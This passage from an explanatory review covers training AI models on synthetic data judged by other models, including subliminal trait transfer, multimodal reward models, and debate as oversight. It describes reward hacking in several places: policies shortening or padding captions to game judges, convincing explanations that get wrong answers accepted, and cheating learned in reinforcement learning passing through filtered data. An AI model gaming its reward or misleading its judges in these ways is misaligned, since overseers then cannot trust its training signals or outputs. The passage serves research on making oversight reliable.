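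Most developers keep their real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied how the error changes depending on whether each round's new data replaces the earlier data or is added to it. In their simplest mathematical case, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so it is ten times as large after ten rounds as after one. Adding the new data instead keeps the error within about 1.64 times its first value. Feng and colleagues (2024) found that filtering with a verifier, even an imperfect one, can also prevent collapse.

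In *Lecture 7* of his course on training language models, Lambert calls model collapse an outdated worry and regards it mostly as a failure of loops in which a single model trains on its own unfiltered output. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) also found less harm than they expected. They trained Llama 2 on generated sentence pairs to see whether it would rely more on a known shortcut, assuming that one sentence follows from another when they share words. The model's reliance on the shortcut did not consistently increase, although real data usually gave better results on the cases designed to expose it. Training on a dataset built around the shortcut drove accuracy on the hardest of those cases towards zero.

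These replies are convincing about variety but less convincing about oversight. Adding real refund conversations restores the rare requests, but it doesn't correct a judge that mislabels them. Verification helps only to the extent that the verifier's errors differ from the generator's.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the data may not reveal everything a model will learn from it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model was prompted to love owls and then continued lists of numbers. The researchers kept only outputs that followed a strict number format and trained a copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training.

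A harmful trait passed between models in the same way. The team fine-tuned a model on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. This model then generated lists of numbers, and the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the filtered lists gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of a set of open-ended questions, while control models almost never did.

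The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models, so the numbers probably don't encode the trait in a way that any model could learn. The team's explanation is that fine-tuning changes the first model's weights in a particular direction. Training a copy of the original model to imitate any of the fine-tuned model's outputs tends to move the copy's weights in the same direction, which gives it the trait too. The team proved a version of this for a single small training step.

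Developers often create the conditions for this by training a model on data from a generator with the same base model, as Constitutional AI does with its revisions. There is no evidence that Constitutional AI passed on a harmful trait this way. But if a generator has learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, removing every visible case of cheating from its output may not prevent the trained model from learning to cheat. Developers should test the generator as well as its data.

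### Mixing sources and sampling for review

Using a generator from a different base model reduces the risk of subliminal transfer and may add variety, but the tests of judges show that it doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Developers can measure the overlap by giving two judges 300 answers known to be wrong. If each judge passes 30 and their mistakes are independent, about three wrong answers should get past both. If 25 get past both, the second judge catches only five of the 30 errors the first one missed.

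Human data is most useful where models are consistently wrong. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says, human preference labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while model labels are the reverse. He estimates that a human label costs from $1 to more than $10 and a model label less than a cent. Part of the human effort should go to a random sample of items that every filter accepted, even though sending people only the items on which the judges disagree would save money. In the earlier example, two judges with identical errors agree on all 200 remaining wrong answers, so reviewers who saw only disagreements would see none of them.

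If a share $r$ of the accepted items is wrong, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains at least one error is $1 - (1 - r)^n$. To reach a chance $C$, developers need

$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - C)}{\ln(1 - r)}$$

If 1% of items contain errors, reviewers need to check 299 items for a 95% chance of finding at least one error, or 459 for a 99% chance. If they recognise only half the errors they see, the rate they can detect falls to 0.5%, and they need to check 598 items for a 95% chance.

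Detecting an error takes fewer items than estimating how common errors are. Ten errors in a sample of 1,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%. A sample of the whole dataset can also miss a problem confined to one part of it. To check each of the ten domains in the earlier grid to the same standard, reviewers would need 299 items from each, or 2,990 in all. They should also read some of the rejected items, in case the filters are discarding honest answers.

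## Extending the method to images and other media

Filters and reviewers can only check an answer against evidence they can perceive. When the evidence is a photograph, a recording or a screen, the policy may describe details that the filter or reviewer can't make out.

Suppose the customer with the blender sends the shop a photo of a thin crack near the base of the jug, and the policy mentions the crack in its reply. If the judge's only input about the photo is a text summary such as "a blender on a kitchen counter", that summary can't be used to check whether the crack is in the photo. If developers have a model generate the photo instead, the picture may lack the requested crack, so the prompt is not a reliable label. *AGFSync* (2024), a method for training image generators, addresses this by splitting the requested description into simple questions and checking the picture against each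 one.

Liu and colleagues also describe generating images with programs that draw charts from tables and render screenshots from web code. The table or code provides an exact record of what the picture contains, which a customer's photo lacks.

### Giving the reward model a caption

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a model, LLaVA-RLHF, to invent fewer details about images. The 2024 proposal cited this study when it called for more modalities.

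The study's preferences came from crowdworkers, who made 10,000 comparisons between two answers about an image for about $3,000. They chose the answer with fewer invented details or, if the two were equal, the more helpful one. GPT-4 had written most of the questions as part of longer conversations. It worked from captions and object positions without seeing the images, so some conversations described things that weren't there. For reinforcement learning, the team used only the first question from each of 50,000 conversations, along with 22,000 questions with known answers from existing datasets.

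The reward model received the images as input but sometimes missed made-up details in answers. Sun and colleagues gave it factual text as well, usually five human-written captions of the image. If an answer describes a woman riding a motorcycle and every caption describes a parked motorcycle, the reward model can detect the error by comparing the texts. The team also penalised long answers, as well as wrong answers to questions with a known answer.

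The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, chosen because an earlier LLaVA model had invented details when answering them. GPT-4 graded the answers from 0 to 6 by comparing them with a human answer and a list of objects in the image. LLaVA-Bench measures general quality, and POPE tests whether a model correctly identifies which objects are present.

| Training | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | POPE |
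|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 1.8 | 86.3 | 82.7 |
| Reward model without factual text | 1.8 | 93.4 | 82.7 |
| Reward model with factual text and penalties | 2.1 | 94.1 | 81.5 |

Without the factual text, the policy earned more reward by writing longer answers, but its MMHal-Bench score did not improve. The full method helped a little, though the comparison can't separate the effects of the captions and the penalties. The paper's reported 60% improvement on MMHal-Bench is consistent with a comparison to the original LLaVA, which scored 1.3, and more than half of that gain came from better SFT data. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which still uses this test, counts any answer that scores below 3 as hallucinated, so an average of 2.1 is poor.

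One of the paper's examples of a more helpful answer identifies a photo's location as the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport, but the reference answer supports only "an airport in Houston". Captions also restrict the method to images that people have already described. If five short captions of a blender don't mention a crack, a reward model that relies on them could treat a correct report of the crack as made up.

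### Checking one claim at a time

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human verdicts with those of an openly available model. The policy answers the same question several times under the same settings, so that its answers differ more in content than in style. A language model splits each answer into single claims, and each claim becomes a yes-or-no question. A judge that can see the image then gives a probability for "yes" and for "no". An answer loses a point for every claim where "no" is more likely, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair becomes the preferred one for DPO.

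Suppose the customer's photo shows the blender on a wooden counter, with a cracked jug, the lid beside it and the power light off. The policy's first answer is "The blender is on a wooden counter. The jug is cracked near the base. The lid is missing. The power light is on." The probabilities below are invented.

| Question for the judge | Yes | No | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the blender on a wooden counter? | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0 |
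| Is the jug cracked near the base? | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Is the lid missing? | 0.20 | 0.75 | −1 |
| Is the power light on? | 0.10 | 0.85 | −1 |

This answer scores −2. The policy's second answer is identical except that it correctly places the lid beside the blender, so it scores −1 and becomes the preferred answer. Training on this pair helps the policy place the lid correctly but does not correct the claim about the light, which both answers contain. If the judge had mistaken the crack for a reflection, an answer that left out the crack would have scored higher than an otherwise identical answer that reported it.

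In the experiments, people agreed with 96.7% of the pairs made this way, compared with 66.7% when the judge scored whole answers, counting ties as agreement in both cases. The next table compares models before and after training, and its second results column is based on human ratings of the answers.

| Model | Descriptions with invented objects (%) | Answers with any invention (%) | Yes-or-no questions about images answered correctly (%) |
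|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 54.5 | 67.1 | 73.5 |
| after training with a 34-billion-parameter judge | 10.5 | 44.5 | 76.8 |
| OmniLMM 12B | 19.4 | 52.7 | 86.5 |
| after training on its own verdicts | 4.5 | 35.6 | 88.0 |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B, from Sun's team | 38.1 | 72.6 | 79.7 |

The improvement is largest for invented objects. Mistakes about colours, numbers, positions and other details are evidently harder to remove, since people still found invented content in 44.5% of the smaller model's answers.

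It was very important that the answers had a similar style. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues replaced the preferred answers with human-annotated ones, and the rate of descriptions with invented objects was 25.7% instead of 10.1%. They suspect that the policy learned superficial differences between human and model writing.

### Rewards for saying less

If a caption is scored only on its false claims, one as short as "The blender is on a counter" gets a perfect score. Yu and colleagues limited this problem by dropping pairs in which the preferred answer was too short. A policy trained with reinforcement learning has more opportunity to exploit it. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), policies rewarded by a judge's overall score for each caption soon invented less, but their captions became much shorter and left out more facts.

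The paper's alternative compares the policy's caption with a reference caption by Gemini 3 Pro. The judge lists the differences, checks each one against the image, and counts omissions as errors. One version of the reward is

$$R = 1 - \frac{E}{WD}$$

where $E$ is the total weight of the policy's errors, $D$ is the number of differences and $W$ is the largest weight an error can have. With this reward, inventions fell steadily and omissions did not rise much. But one error of the greatest weight among four differences gives a reward of 0.75, while the same error as the only difference gives 0. A policy could therefore earn more by adding correct but trivial details. The same Gemini model also wrote the references, supplied the rewards and graded the main test, so the policy may have learned to exploit errors that the test could not detect.

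Another way to reward completeness is to score each answer against a checklist that separates essential facts from optional ones, as *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) does. But *CCCaption* (2026) reports that a captioning model rewarded for completeness and not for correctness hallucinated slightly more than the model it started from.

Splitting answers into claims can also penalise honest doubt. The instructions in *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for checking answers about images, turn "the jug appears to be cracked" into "the jug is cracked". If developers based rewards on such claims, the policy would lose as much reward for a cautious mistake as for a confident one.

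### Judges swayed by explanations

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges an image, a question and an answer, with or without an explanation. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers and explanations.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, alone / with explanation (%) | Right answers rejected, alone / with explanation (%) |
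|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.5 / 32.3 | 9.5 / 10.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6 / 72.9 | 9.5 / 8.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.2 / 74.0 | 27.4 / 9.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.3 / 89.6 | 19.0 / 4.8 |
| Average of all 14 | 57.6 / 70.3 | 23.3 / 12.6 |

On average, explanations made the judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, without clearly changing how well they told the two apart. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as plain explanations. The judges already did poorly without explanations. GPT-5.4 accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers, even though the researchers had kept only questions that it could answer correctly with extended thinking.

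A policy trained against such a judge could earn reward by giving convincing explanations for wrong answers. Checking claims separately may work partly because it removes the surrounding argument, although Cai and colleagues did not test this. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges agreed with one annotator on 90.1% to 95.0% of individual claims. Another annotator was more lenient and accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 had flagged as unsupported.

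A judge that never sees the image can be much less accurate. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tests whether models describe things that aren't there when given a blank or unrelated picture. On a sample that people also labelled, two judges flagged invented content in 39% and 49% of answers, while people found it in 24.6%. Some of the flagged answers had accurately described the unrelated picture. For the model before it was trained to decline, the estimated rate was 74.1% using a judge without the image and 44.8% using one with it, and the human estimate was lower than both.

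*MJ1* (2026) has the judge describe the image before reading the arguments, then check each claim against that description. If the description omits a detail, such as a crack, the judge may reject a true claim about it. People can't always tell whether a claim about an image is true either. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) separates obvious invented details, which at least 80% of people detect, from elusive ones, which people often miss or take longer to verify.

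### Debate and revision on visual tasks

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested debate on college-level questions with images, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters and the judge. All three could see the images. Results with debate did not differ significantly from results when the judge answered alone (p = 0.11). The judge had the same abilities and information as the debaters, so this is weak evidence about overseeing a more capable model.

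In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), the judge could not see the image being debated. When two models with about 7 billion parameters gave different answers, each described the image and defended its own answer for two rounds. The judge, a text-only model with 32 billion parameters, then decided between them. The table gives each model's accuracy on the questions where it disagreed with another model.

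| Model | Debate (%) | Consultancy (%) | Alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 60.5 | 59.9 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 58.6 | 55.3 | 45.2 |
| Molmo-D | 58.7 | 51.7 | 37.7 |
| Molmo-O | 59.3 | 46.5 | 30.7 |

Debate gave the best results for every model, but its advantage over consultancy nearly disappeared for the strongest one. The judge's only disadvantage relative to the debaters was that it could not see the image. Part of the gain probably came from the judge's own reasoning, because it was more than four times the size of the debaters and trained to reason, and two of the three test sets required mathematics or college-level knowledge.

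The debates also produced useful training data. Fine-tuning an older model, LLaVA 1.5, on the judge's reasoning from debates raised its average accuracy from 45.3% to 52.1% on question types left out of training. Fine-tuning it on reasoning from consultancy lowered accuracy to 43.4%. The same judge wrote both sets, so the debates must account for some of the difference. But as Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge, a fluent false description can mislead a judge that cannot see the image.

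Developers have also used revision to build preference pairs. In *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026), a model corrects its own answers and several open models verify the corrections. GPT-4o strongly preferred the corrected answers in a sample of 500 pairs. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) uses critiques to rewrite flawed answers and keeps a pair if either of two judges approves it. This rule is lenient. If each judge independently passed 10% of bad pairs, 19% would be kept.

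A judge's preference for the revised answer doesn't show that the policy now perceives more. In Yu's experiment, the share of descriptions with invented objects fell by 44 percentage points, but LLaVA 1.5's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about images rose by only 3.3. Training seems to have mainly changed what the model mentioned. *ClaimDiff-RL* kept the image-processing part of its model fixed, so any improvement had to come from better use of the same visual information. Developers could test perception more directly by showing the policy two copies of the blender photo, one with the crack edited out, and asking about the jug.

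### How far the proposal has come

For still images, developers have carried out much of the 2024 proposal, with models now writing the questions, answers, critiques and verdicts. In most of these training experiments, the judge was larger or more capable than the policy. Using such a judge makes labels cheaper but doesn't test oversight of a more capable policy. OmniLMM's training on its own verdicts comes closer to such a test, as do the debates in which the judge can't see the image. Several of the 2026 experiments use LLaVA 1.5, an open model from 2023, so their gains may not carry over to current systems.

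*LineupRL* (2026) uses time series, such as temperature records, instead of photographs. It rewards each caption according to whether a fixed model can match it to the right series, so the reward depends on a task with a known answer rather than a judgment of quality. The fixed model still has to be competent at matching. In one direction of the test, two of the five models the researchers tried had an accuracy of only 0.26 to 0.33 on some captions, when guessing would give 0.25.

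None of these training experiments shows how well the methods work on video, speech or agents that operate a screen. A claim about a video can be true at one moment and false at the next, and a transcript of a call leaves out the speaker's tone. Screen-using agents may be easier to check in one respect, because the software behind the screen can record what they did. For example, a shop's database could confirm that an agent issued a refund, but not that it read the customer's photo correctly.
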